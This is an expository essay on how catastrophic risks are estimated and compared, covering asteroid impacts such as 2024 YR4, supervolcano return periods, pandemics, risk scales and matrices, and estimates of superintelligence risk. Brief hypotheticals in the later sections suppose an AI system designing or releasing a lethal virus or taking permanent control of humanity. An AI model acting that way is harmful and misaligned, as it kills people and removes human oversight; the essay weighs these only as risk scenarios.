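*Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026) quotes an earlier calculation for larger objects, which gave a lower annual impact probability per object (p) of 1.66 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying that by the 830 objects wider than a kilometre gives roughly one impact every 700,000 years.

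| Width | Annual rate | Chance within 70 years | Same, counting only undiscovered objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 140 m | 4–9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.3–0.6% | 0.15–0.34% |
| Over 1 km | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01% | 0.0005% |

Small asteroids allow a direct test of such models, because satellites record them exploding in the atmosphere. *NEOMOD 2* (2023) reports that objects about ten metres wide are observed to arrive roughly once a decade, but its model gives an interval at least 1.7 times as long. Estimates of the impact rate for the 140-metre class have varied more, from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year since 1941, but they show no trend as the catalogue has grown. Nugent and colleagues take this as a sign that the undiscovered asteroids move much like the known ones, except for objects from outside the solar system, of which astronomers have seen too few to judge.

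### How finding an asteroid lowers the chance

The last column of the table is lower because astronomers can calculate the path of any asteroid they have found, and no known asteroid has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth. Surveys have found between 38% and 55% of objects wider than 140 metres, depending on the estimate. Nugent and colleagues note that one could subtract that share from the risk.

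Astronomers have tracked 95% of objects wider than a kilometre. Subtracting these leaves a twentieth of the one in 7,000 chance per century, or one in 140,000, which is close to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's figure of one in 120,000.

People may also be able to push an asteroid off course. NASA's DART spacecraft hit an asteroid's moon about 150 metres wide and changed its speed by 2.6 millimetres per second. With years or decades of warning, a push that small could make an asteroid miss Earth, so the chance of an impact depends partly on what people do.

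### The case of 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December 2024. It is about 60 metres wide, too small for the table above but large enough to destroy a city. The calculated chance of an impact passed 1% on 27 January 2025, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first formal warning, to the United Nations' space office, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 peaked at 3.1%, the highest ever calculated for an asteroid, before further observations ruled out that impact.

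By June 2025, the same asteroid, 2024 YR4, had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. The James Webb Space Telescope observed it on 18 and 26 February 2026, and astronomers now expect it to pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon (Strickland, 2026, *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*). Live Science's *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals* gives 21,200 kilometres, measured from the Moon's surface. The February observations rule out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years (Farnocchia, 2026, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*).

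The chance tripled before it fell to zero, which is normal. Small errors in measuring an asteroid's position become large errors in predicting where it will be years later, so early calculations only place it somewhere along a strip of space on the date in question. Suppose, to simplify, that every point on the strip is equally likely and that the Earth, which is 12,700 kilometres wide, lies across it. If the strip is 1.27 million kilometres long, the chance of an impact is 1%. If new observations shorten it to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.1%. More observations shorten the strip further, usually until the Earth lies outside it.

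If such calculations are well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 asteroids given a 3.1% chance of impact will miss, so the all-clear doesn't show that the estimate was a mistake. Astronomers grade these objects on the Torino and Palermo scales, which reflect the energy of a possible impact as well as its probability.

### Supervolcanoes and the missing eruptions

Volcanologists can't calculate when a particular volcano will erupt decades ahead, so they rely on how often eruptions have happened. They measure size by the mass of material thrown out:

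M = log₁₀(mass in kilograms) − 7.

Each whole step in eruption magnitude means ten times as much erupted material. A super-eruption has a magnitude of at least 8, so it ejects at least 10¹⁵ kilograms, or a trillion tonnes. The return period is the average wait for an eruption of a given size or larger.

Mason and colleagues (2004) used a list of 42 such eruptions over the past 36 million years. That is an average of one every 860,000 years, but the true interval must be shorter because erosion and mountain-building have destroyed or buried many of the deposits. The paper's rates correspond to one eruption every 45,000 to 714,000 years.

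*The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) instead uses 1,379 eruptions of all sizes from the past 100,000 years. Even in this younger record, the number of recorded eruptions rises steeply towards the present, presumably because people have become better at recording them. For each size class below magnitude 7.5, the researchers judged by eye how far back the record is complete and dropped everything earlier. For larger eruptions, they kept the whole 100,000 years but allowed for some eruptions being missing.

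Rougier and colleagues also noticed that the recorded magnitudes cluster at whole numbers. The records list 163 eruptions at the bottom of their possible range, such as 6.0 for an eruption known only to lie between 6.0 and 6.9, which makes large eruptions look rarer than they are. They removed nearly all of those entries and sorted the rest into broad classes. They then fitted a smooth curve relating size to frequency, so that the many smaller eruptions help to estimate the rate of the largest ones. The curve gives super-eruptions a return period of 17,000 years.

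| Estimate | Return period | Chance within 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rougier and colleagues, best estimate | 17,000 years | 0.41% |
| Rougier and colleagues, 95% range | 5,200–48,000 years | 0.15–1.3% |
| Mason and colleagues, range | 45,000–714,000 years | 0.01–0.16% |

Scientific American's odds, which come to 0.07% over 70 years, fall within the older range. The newer best estimate is about six times higher.

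Part of that increase comes from eruptions that nobody has found. The record contains only four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5, and the curve suggests there should be about three times as many. That inference is fair if the largest eruptions follow the same pattern as smaller ones, but they may not. *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions* (2010) describes a model that works well up to magnitude 7 but, when extended beyond 8, implies a maximum size much smaller than that of known eruptions. A different mechanism may therefore operate above magnitude 7. The older estimate also has problems, because it covers 36 million years in which many deposits disappeared and the eruption rate probably varied. For now, the 70-year chance could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1%.

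Rougier and colleagues prefer annual probabilities to return periods, which they think can mislead people who aren't experts. Newspaper coverage supports their concern. Imperial College London's notice of a talk about the paper, *Apocalyptic volcanic super eruption that could DESTROY civilisation is much closer*, takes its title from a Daily Mail headline, but no eruption had become closer. If super-eruptions happen at a constant rate, one is never "due", and the chance of one in the next 70 years is the same whether the last happened a century ago or 70,000 years ago.

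### Why past pandemics are a poor guide

*Global, regional, and national impact of epidemic disasters on health workforce equality* lists 1,185 epidemics between 1990 and 2019, about 40 a year. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had the most, with 72, followed by Nigeria with 55 and India with 40. Epidemics became more frequent in many low- and middle-income countries over those 30 years.

As with volcanoes, better recording may explain some of the increase. But unlike supervolcanic eruptions, the emergence and spread of diseases depend partly on human activity. Crowded cities and air travel help infections spread, while vaccines and monitoring help stop them. Laboratories can make vaccines but can also release pathogens by accident. A rate from the 17th century, or even the 1990s, reflects a time when these influences were stronger or weaker than they are now.

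A change in a hazard's annual chance can have a large effect over 70 years. If a severe pandemic has a 1% chance of starting this year and that chance never changes, the 70-year chance is about 50%. If the annual chance climbs steadily to 3%, the 70-year chance is about 75%, and if it falls steadily to 0.5%, about 41%. Historical records can help set the starting figure, but someone has to judge whether the annual chance will rise or fall.

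### The limit set by humanity's survival

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used humanity's survival to assess the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. Adding up the known hazards would leave those out.

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural hazards caused human extinction at a constant annual rate μ, the chance of surviving for t years would be e^(−μt). At a rate of one in 10,000 per year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be e⁻²⁰, or about one in 500 million. Humans have survived that long, so the rate was almost certainly lower.

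To find a limit, they looked for the rate at which our survival would have had only a one in ten chance:

e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1, so μ = 2.303 / 200,000 = 1.15 × 10⁻⁵.

That is one in 87,000 a year, or 0.08% (one in 1,240) over 70 years. A much more cautious limit, which replaces the one in ten with one in a million, allows a rate of up to 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ (one in 14,000) a year, or 0.48% over 70 years. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the one-in-ten limit tenfold, to 0.008% over 70 years.

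These are upper limits, and the true figure may be far lower. The probability that the true rate is below the one-in-ten limit also depends on how plausible each rate seemed beforehand, so it is not necessarily 90%. The calculation covers only extinction, so the limit would be the same even if our ancestors had lived through several disasters that each killed a tenth of humanity.

The limit also covers only hazards that have stayed constant or declined, so it may not cover natural diseases, which modern travel could carry to places they would never have reached before. But anyone who claims that a natural disease has a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern conditions have made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous, by the most cautious estimate of the limit, or 870 times, by the strictest.

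### Only survivors can look back

One objection is that only species that survive long enough to develop science can make this calculation. If developing science always takes 200,000 years, every species that dates its own fossils will find a history at least that long, however dangerous its world is. Its survival would then be no evidence of how dangerous that world is.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a second event to the model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own past. In the simplest version, this happens by chance at a constant annual rate θ. Counting only species that get that far, the likelihood of surviving t years changes from e^(−μt) to

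e^(−μt) × [1 + (μ/θ)(1 − e^(−θt))].

The correction is largest when θ is close to zero, where the expression in brackets approaches 1 + μt. Setting the result to 0.1, as before, gives a limit of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵. This raises the 70-year figure from 0.08% to 0.14%, while the cautious limit rises by only a fifth.

The survivorship bias is small because observers in a dangerous world would usually see a short history. If a species typically lasts 1,000 years, the few that develop science must do so unusually early, and they will look back on about 1,000 years of history. Humanity's history of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence that our world is fairly safe.

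This reasoning fails if early success is impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried models in which the chance of success rises with time, in which several steps must happen in order, and in which science takes a fixed period to develop. If that period is nearly 200,000 years, our survival is no evidence about the risk, and the other two models can come close to this result when their settings make early success almost impossible. The researchers find such settings implausible, because art and advanced tools appeared in Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that human development varied a great deal, but people who could make art were still far from having the science to date fossils.

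Evidence from other species is more convincing, because their extinction has little to do with whether humans became scientists. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite typical extinction rates for mammals of up to 1.8 per million species-years, well below the limit. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

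### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues, whose warning about tiny calculated probabilities came up earlier, express it as a formula in which X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A scientific report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose it is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance if it is. Then

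P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The result is a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case, in which a physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole, although nobody can be that sure of an argument.

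Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, so an error rate of one in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. A safety argument for an earlier American collider put the risk below two in a billion a year, but it needed about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found that the argument had not allowed for the fact that only survivors can look back.

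Smaller errors are common even in careful work. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who include Ord, write that super-eruptions every 17,000 years would exceed their limit of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year, but 1/17,000 is 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is below that limit. They also report a survival chance of one in 200 million where their formula gives one in 485 million. Neither error affects their conclusions.

Ord and colleagues say that a flawed argument for a near-zero estimate has probably understated the danger, because almost any other value is higher. They agree that, in general, a flawed argument could just as well have overstated it. Adding a second, independent argument reduces the risk of error, since both are less likely to be wrong than either one alone.

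Natural hazards have an extra safeguard, since old records limit how bad a mistake can be. After the surveys, the 70-year chance of an impact by a one-kilometre asteroid is about one in 200,000. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the surveys have in fact removed none of the risk. The chance would then be the long-run figure of one in 10,000, so the total is

0.99 × 0.000005 + 0.01 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.000006,

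or about one in 170,000, which is hardly different. In the same way, the survival limit restricts the total for natural extinction even if every separate estimate is wrong.

### What carries over to superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that superintelligence has no past cases to count and no theory to calculate from. N × p and the return period are therefore undefined, and nobody can calculate its arrival as astronomers calculate the path of 2024 YR4. People can count smaller AI accidents, but extending that record to superintelligence would assume that the same process produces both, which is doubtful even for small and large volcanic eruptions.

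The survival limit also fails here, because our ancestors never faced this hazard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude human-made risks for this reason, and list artificial general intelligence among the technologies that people shouldn't dismiss too quickly. Counting only the 70 years since 1956, when AI research got its name, gives a one-in-ten limit of 2.303/70, or 3.3% a year. That limit excludes almost nothing, since it allows up to a 90% chance of extinction over the next 70 years.

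The model-error formula still applies to estimates of AI risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny, so a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake would hardly change them. But arguments about superintelligence are much more likely than that to be mistaken. Suppose an argument gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and has an even chance of being sound. If the chance of catastrophe is zero when the argument is unsound, the total is 5%. If it is 30%, the total is 20%. The total therefore depends mainly on the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. The argument doesn't supply that number, and there is no evidence from craters, ash layers or fossils to limit it.

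## Scoring how much harm an event would do

The 1-to-10 danger scores in threat ratings form an ordinal scale, which ranks events without measuring how far apart they are. An event scored 6 is worse than one scored 4, but it could be slightly worse or a thousand times worse. The letters A to J would give readers the same information, so multiplying a score by a probability doesn't produce a meaningful result.

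People do multiply danger scores by probabilities, because the result looks like a measure of overall risk. The destruction rankings that Scientific American published in 2010 show why this fails. Over 70 years, the magazine's odds come to about 80% for a pandemic, which it ranked 4, and about 21% for nuclear war, which it ranked 6. Multiplying gives

- pandemic: 0.80 × 4 = 3.2
- nuclear war: 0.21 × 6 = 1.3

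so the pandemic seems more than twice as bad. Now suppose that each step up the ranking means ten times as many deaths, so that a 4 stands for 10⁴ units of harm and a 6 for 10⁶:

- pandemic: 0.80 × 10,000 = 8,000
- nuclear war: 0.21 × 1,000,000 = 210,000

Nuclear war is now about 26 times worse. Both calculations keep the magazine's order, and the article contains no basis for choosing between them. The two threats swap places if each step up the scale means roughly twice the harm of the step below.

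The magazine's own descriptions don't fit a tenfold step either. A nuclear exchange, ranked 6, would kill hundreds of millions of people. If each step were tenfold, a "Black Death–style" pandemic, ranked 4, would kill only a few million, and anything ranked 8 would kill more people than exist. The ten-kilometre asteroid, ranked 9, is a "species ender", so the bubble that destroys the universe, ranked 10, couldn't kill any more humans. Runaway warming is ranked only 3, although it would turn hundreds of millions of people into refugees. John Matson and John Pavlus, who set the rankings, evidently considered several kinds of damage but didn't explain how they weighed them.

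A danger score can still settle some comparisons. If one threat is both more likely and ranked as more destructive than another, it is the greater risk, however large the steps between scores are. By the magazine's figures, nuclear war is therefore a greater risk than a supervolcano, and a pandemic is a greater risk than runaway warming. But this rule settles only 5 of the 28 pairs in the list, or 7 if we treat the nearly identical chances of warming, a solar superstorm and nuclear war as equal. In all the other pairs, which are the ones readers most need help comparing, one threat is more likely and the other more destructive.

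### Two scales for asteroids

Astronomers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology created the Torino scale in 1999 to warn the public about possible impacts. It runs from 0, for virtually no risk, to 10, for a certain "global climatic catastrophe" (Adler, 2005, *Impact risk scale revised*). Astronomers toned down the scale in 2005 after several years of controversial warnings.

A Torino number combines the chance of an impact with its energy, so it doesn't measure only how much harm the impact would do. A huge asteroid with a tiny chance of hitting the Earth scores 0. Multiplying a Torino number by the chance of impact would count that chance twice.

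The scale suits the public better than specialists, as Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, explained. An asteroid gets the same score whether it might hit in 90 days or 90 years, and any impact below one megaton of TNT gets 0, however certain it is. Whole numbers also hide large differences. Two of the possible impacts they listed, both calculated from early observations, scored 1 on the Torino scale:

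| Possible impact | Chance | Energy (megatons) | Chance × energy (megatons) | Torino | Palermo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 XF11 in 2040 | 1 in 50,000 | 240,000 | 4.9 | 1 | −0.45 |
| 2000 SG344 in 2030 | 1 in 500 | 1.1 | 0.0022 | 1 | −2.59 |

Multiplying chance by energy is valid because a megaton is the same amount of energy everywhere on the scale. By this measure, the first threat was more than 2,000 times as large as the second.

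The last column gives values on the Palermo scale, which Chesley and colleagues proposed for use among astronomers. It compares a predicted impact with the background risk, meaning the chance that some asteroid at least as powerful will hit the Earth in the meantime:

P = log₁₀[p / (f × T)], where f = 0.03 × E^(−4/5)

Here p is the chance of the predicted impact, T is the number of years until it, E is its energy in megatons, and f is the annual rate of impacts with at least that energy. For 1997 XF11, E is 240,000, so f is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The possible impact was about 38 years away, which makes the background risk 5.7 × 10⁻⁵. Then

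P = log₁₀(2.0 × 10⁻⁵ / 5.7 × 10⁻⁵) = log₁₀(0.35) ≈ −0.45.

The predicted impact was therefore about a third as likely as a random one of that size. Astronomers later found the asteroid in archival images and ruled the impact out. A Palermo value of 0 means that a predicted impact is as likely as a random one of that size, and each whole step up or down changes the ratio tenfold. According to Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System*, Apophis, an asteroid discovered in 2004, reached 1.10 on the Palermo scale, or about 13 times the background risk, and 4 on the Torino scale. Further observations then lowered both values.

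Because the ratio has a fixed meaning, astronomers can add the ratios for several possible impacts. The ratios for eight possible encounters with 1997 XF11 add up to 0.46, which gives the asteroid an overall Palermo value of −0.34.

The Palermo scale doesn't measure how destructive an impact would be. Chesley and colleagues tested it on Eros, a very large asteroid with roughly a one in a million chance of hitting the Earth about a million years from now. The impact would release some 160 million megatons, yet its Palermo value is only −3.9. The value is low because the chance that some asteroid at least as powerful will hit the Earth during those million years is about 0.8% by the formula above, roughly 8,000 times the chance for Eros. Nobody can calculate a Palermo value for superintelligence, because it has no background rate.

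A danger score could still use a logarithm. If it were the base-10 logarithm of the number of deaths, a 6 would mean a million deaths and a 9 would mean a billion. A war that killed 300 million people would score about 8.5, and the death of everyone alive would score 9.9. Readers could convert the score back into deaths before multiplying by a probability. The score would not measure other harms, such as refugees, ruined economies or lost freedom.

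### The British risk register

Governments have to compare threats that do very different kinds of damage. The UK Government published its official list of emergencies, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. Officials score each emergency from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
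|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 25% | catastrophic |
| 4 | 5–25% | significant |
| 3 | 1–5% | moderate |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | limited |
| 1 | under 0.2% | minor |

They score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They consider harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The most severe consequences determine the score.

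A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen gets a 5 for impact and a 4 for likelihood. A likelihood of 4 means a 5–25% chance in five years, or 51–98% over 70 years at a constant rate, a range that includes Scientific American's 80%. A national power cut also gets a 5 for impact, and this year officials raised the loss of drinking water to 5 after finding that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had thought. These three emergencies are not equally bad, but they share a score because the top band has no upper limit. Human extinction would get a 5 too. The MIT study's five-point severity scale had the same weakness.

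The likelihood scores are also hard to compare because they cover different periods. Officials estimate the chance of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but the chance of deliberate attacks over two, because those threats change faster. A score of 3 therefore means a 1–5% chance over five years for a flood, but over two years for a cyberattack. If the yearly chance of the cyberattack stayed the same, its chance over five years would be about 2.5–12%.

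The guide's list of the most significant risks includes pandemics, floods, heatwaves, snow and severe space weather, but not asteroids or volcanoes. The government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a continuous challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life, and assesses it by a different method, so AI has no score on the same scale. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks. Officials also consider how AI could make emergencies on the main list worse, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

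In February 2026, the government was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), the minister responsible, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. That label suits a slow loss of jobs, but a sudden loss of control seems to fit the government's definition of an "acute" risk, a distinct event that requires an emergency response. For now, readers can't use the register to compare the risk from superintelligence with the risk from a flood.

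### Why a matrix can rank risks the wrong way round

The register plots likelihood against impact on a grid called a risk matrix. Many organisations give each cell a colour or a priority, and some multiply the two scores. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that people use risk matrices in areas ranging from terrorism to highway construction, although little research has tested whether they improve decisions. Many people believe that the ranking in a matrix reflects an underlying numerical ranking, according to Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009). Cox showed that the two rankings agree only under certain conditions, and that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

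The following case uses the British likelihood bands and two invented hazards. Suppose that an impact score of 4 means 1,000 to 10,000 deaths.

| Hazard | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Likelihood score | Impact score | Scores multiplied | Chance × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 6% | 1,200 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 72 |
| Chemical leak | 4% | 9,000 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 360 |

The flood gets the higher priority even though the leak has five times the expected deaths. This is because the small difference in likelihood crosses a border between bands and the much larger difference in deaths doesn't. Recolouring the grid won't help, because when two hazards have the same impact score, any sensible matrix gives the one with the higher likelihood score at least as high a priority. Narrower bands would make such mistakes smaller but could not rule them out.

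*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of the same reversal in two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard, and favours fully numerical methods. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) reports that the risk analyst Douglas Hubbard objects to scoring methods in general, and that many official standards endorse them.

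One defender of matrices, the risk consultant Talbot (2018), accepts most of Cox's findings, including that a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. But he argues that a matrix helps a group stay on the subject, apply some consistency and concentrate on the worst threats, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also thinks critics judge matrices without considering the information people put into them. He compares this to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't show how people use the drug.

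These points are fair for a workshop, where someone can object that 9,000 deaths and 1,200 deaths don't belong in the same band. They don't help readers of a published list, who see only the scores.

### The World Economic Forum's severity ratings

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* rates AI and natural hazards on the same severity scale. In August and September 2025, 1,105 people from business, universities, governments and other organisations rated the severity of 33 global risks from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. They had to consider harm to populations, the economy and environmental resources worldwide. The Forum then ranked the risks by average score.

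In the World Economic Forum's ranking of risks, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th for the next two years but 5th for the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. Extreme weather came 4th for the two-year period and 1st for the ten-year period. Natural disasters unrelated to weather, such as earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, came last for the ten-year period.

These rankings can reflect how likely an event is as well as how much harm it would do. The question asked for the "likely impact" of each risk over a period, so a rater could give a terrible event a low score because it probably won't happen in time. That may be why volcanoes came last. The Forum suggests that AI ranked low for the next two years partly because respondents saw its dangers as distant. Multiplying these ratings by a probability would therefore count at least some of the probability twice. The AI category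 also covers far more than superintelligence, so a rater who gave it a 6 may have been thinking of unemployment.

Averaging the ratings treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee. An average also doesn't show how much the raters disagreed. It would be 4 if they all chose 4, or if half chose 1 and half chose 7.

### Harm bands for superintelligence

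A single rater scoring superintelligence can have the same problem as a divided group. She may think such machines could either cure most diseases or kill everyone, but she has to express both beliefs in one danger score. The scale also can't represent the good outcomes, since its lowest score still stands for some harm.

A better method is to divide the possible outcomes into bands and ask for the probability of each, given that superintelligence arrives. In this invented example, two raters, Ines and Omar, also give each band a danger score.

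| Outcome, if superintelligence arrives | Danger score | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great benefit, fewer than 1 million deaths | 1 | 5% | 60% |
| Mixed results, fewer than 1 million deaths | 3 | 43% | 6% |
| 1 million to 800 million deaths | 5 | 50% | 3% |
| More than 800 million deaths, with survivors | 8 | 2% | 1% |
| Human extinction | 10 | 0% | 30% |
| **Average danger score** | | **4.0** | **4.0** |

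Ines and Omar would both rate superintelligence 4 in a magazine, the same rating Scientific American gave a pandemic. But Omar's probability of a great benefit is twelve times Ines's, and he also sees a 30% chance of extinction, which she rules out. Adding the last two bands gives the chance that more than 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, will die. That chance is 2% for Ines and 31% for Omar.

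All these figures assume that superintelligence arrives. If both raters think it has a 60% chance of arriving within 70 years, the chance that it arrives and kills more than a tenth of humanity is 1.2% for Ines and about 19% for Omar. Some of those deaths could come after the 70 years, for instance if the machine arrives in the 69th year. To estimate the chance of this harm by 2096, the organisers have to ask about harm by that year as well as arrival by then.

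The borders between bands need as much care as the probabilities. The bands must not overlap or leave gaps, and the worst outcomes need their own bands so that a costly accident doesn't count the same as extinction. Counting deaths also misses some outcomes that people fear. If machines took permanent control but let people live, the outcome would wrongly fall under "mixed results" in the table, so it should have its own row. Raters may disagree on the moral question of whether it is better or worse than a war that kills a billion people, and with a separate row readers can apply their own answer. Readers can also judge extinction for themselves if it has its own row. Some people consider it far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive because it also prevents all future generations.

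NASA (2026) describes a model that simulates the blast, heat and tsunami from many possible versions of an asteroid impact, then calculates the probabilities of different amounts of damage and numbers of people affected. The modellers can draw on physics and population maps. For superintelligence, the probabilities have to come from people's judgement, so the layout of the question may affect them, as it may have done in AI Impacts' survey. If people spread their percentages over whatever rows they see, a table with four kinds of disaster and one kind of success would make disaster look more likely. Organisers could check for this by giving half the raters a table with fewer disaster rows and comparing the total probability each half gives to disaster.

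## Putting AI and natural hazards on one scale

A fair comparison between a superintelligent machine and a volcano takes five steps:

1. Set one threshold of harm. The examples below use the death of more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years.
2. Set one period, and require both the event and the deaths to fall within it.
3. Estimate the chance of the event and the chance that it does that much harm if it happens, then multiply.
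4. Give each of those two chances a range.
5. Write down the evidence for each, including who judged it and when.

Natural hazards need step 3 too, though it is easy to skip because an eruption already sounds like a catastrophe. A supervolcano could erupt without killing a tenth of humanity, so its return period shouldn't be compared directly with a forecast of an AI catastrophe.

### Counting each disaster once

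Suppose an AI system designs a virus and the virus kills a billion people. That disaster fits both the AI row of a table and the pandemic row. If each row shows 3% and the shared disasters account for 1 percentage point, the chance of at least one is

3% + 3% − 1% = 5%,

and a reader who adds the rows gets 6%. The disaster can also fall between two rows. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, describes a 2022 tournament that asked about biological weapons used by states and by "non-state actors". An AI that released a pathogen on its own might count as neither. Williams thinks this could help explain why biology experts gave engineered pathogens a much higher overall risk than other forecasters did, although the two groups gave fairly similar answers about laboratory leaks and weapons.

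One solution is to count only the risk that AI adds. If the chance of an engineered pandemic is 2% without AI and 3% with it, AI's share is 1 percentage point. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which covers AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, largely treats AI this way, as something that makes other disasters more likely.

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, pushed this reasoning furthest. A machine with no connection to the outside world can't hurt anyone, he argued, so the danger comes from what it can control, such as laboratories and nuclear weapons, and people control those already. If N people or machines can each end civilisation with a yearly chance P, the median time until one of them does is

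ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)).

If each of 3,000 molecular biologists had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization, civilization's median lifespan would be 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same annual chance would shorten that by only 28 days.

The result depends heavily on giving the machine the same yearly chance of ending civilisation (P) as a biologist. Sotos also considered a machine with a 5% yearly chance. He said this would equal adding about 50,000 biologists, which he considers a likelier and nearer threat than the machine. But adding such a machine to his original 3,000 biologists cuts civilisation's median lifespan from 231 years to about 13. On his account, superintelligence is unimportant only if a very large number of people will soon be able to end civilisation without it.

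The risk from AI overlaps little with the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes, because no one expects an AI to cause an impact or an eruption. The overlap matters most when a table also includes pandemics or nuclear war, which an AI might help cause.

### Three earlier comparisons

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong reviewed the literature for the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation in 2015. The philosopher Toby Ord published his own estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). The Forecasting Research Institute and Williams later listed some of these figures side by side, but warned that the outcomes differ slightly.

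| | Sandberg and Bostrom | Pamlin and Armstrong | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Human extinction | Extinction, or a collapse without recovery | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential |
| By | 2100 | 2115 | 2120 |
| AI | 5% | 0–10% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Engineered disease | 2% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Supervolcano | | 0.00003% | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet | | 0.00013% | 0.0001% |

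In 2008, participants' median estimate of the chance that a superintelligent AI would kill a billion people was 5%, the same as for extinction. It's more likely that many of them hadn't separated the two outcomes than that they thought any machine that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone.

Pamlin and Armstrong's range for AI starts at zero, so their report doesn't establish that AI is a greater threat than an asteroid. They also put the risk from asteroids at four times the risk from supervolcanoes, whereas Ord put the risk from supervolcanoes at a hundred times the risk from asteroids. These two careful comparisons disagree about which natural hazard is the greater risk, even though both hazards have geological records.

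The outcome Ord estimates is the broadest, because it includes a permanent dictatorship that leaves everyone alive. He wrote that his figures allow for people taking the risks more seriously in future, and that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size would still leave his 10% for AI far above his 0.01% for all natural hazards together. But both figures come from one person, so a reader who distrusts his judgement about AI learns little from comparing them.

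### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, wanted to know whether argument could lead specialists and good forecasters to the same estimate. In a call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, his team promised to team them up on AI, biology, climate and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

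Participants made their forecasts in four stages. They first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. Each team kept a shared page with its best arguments for high, low and middling estimates.

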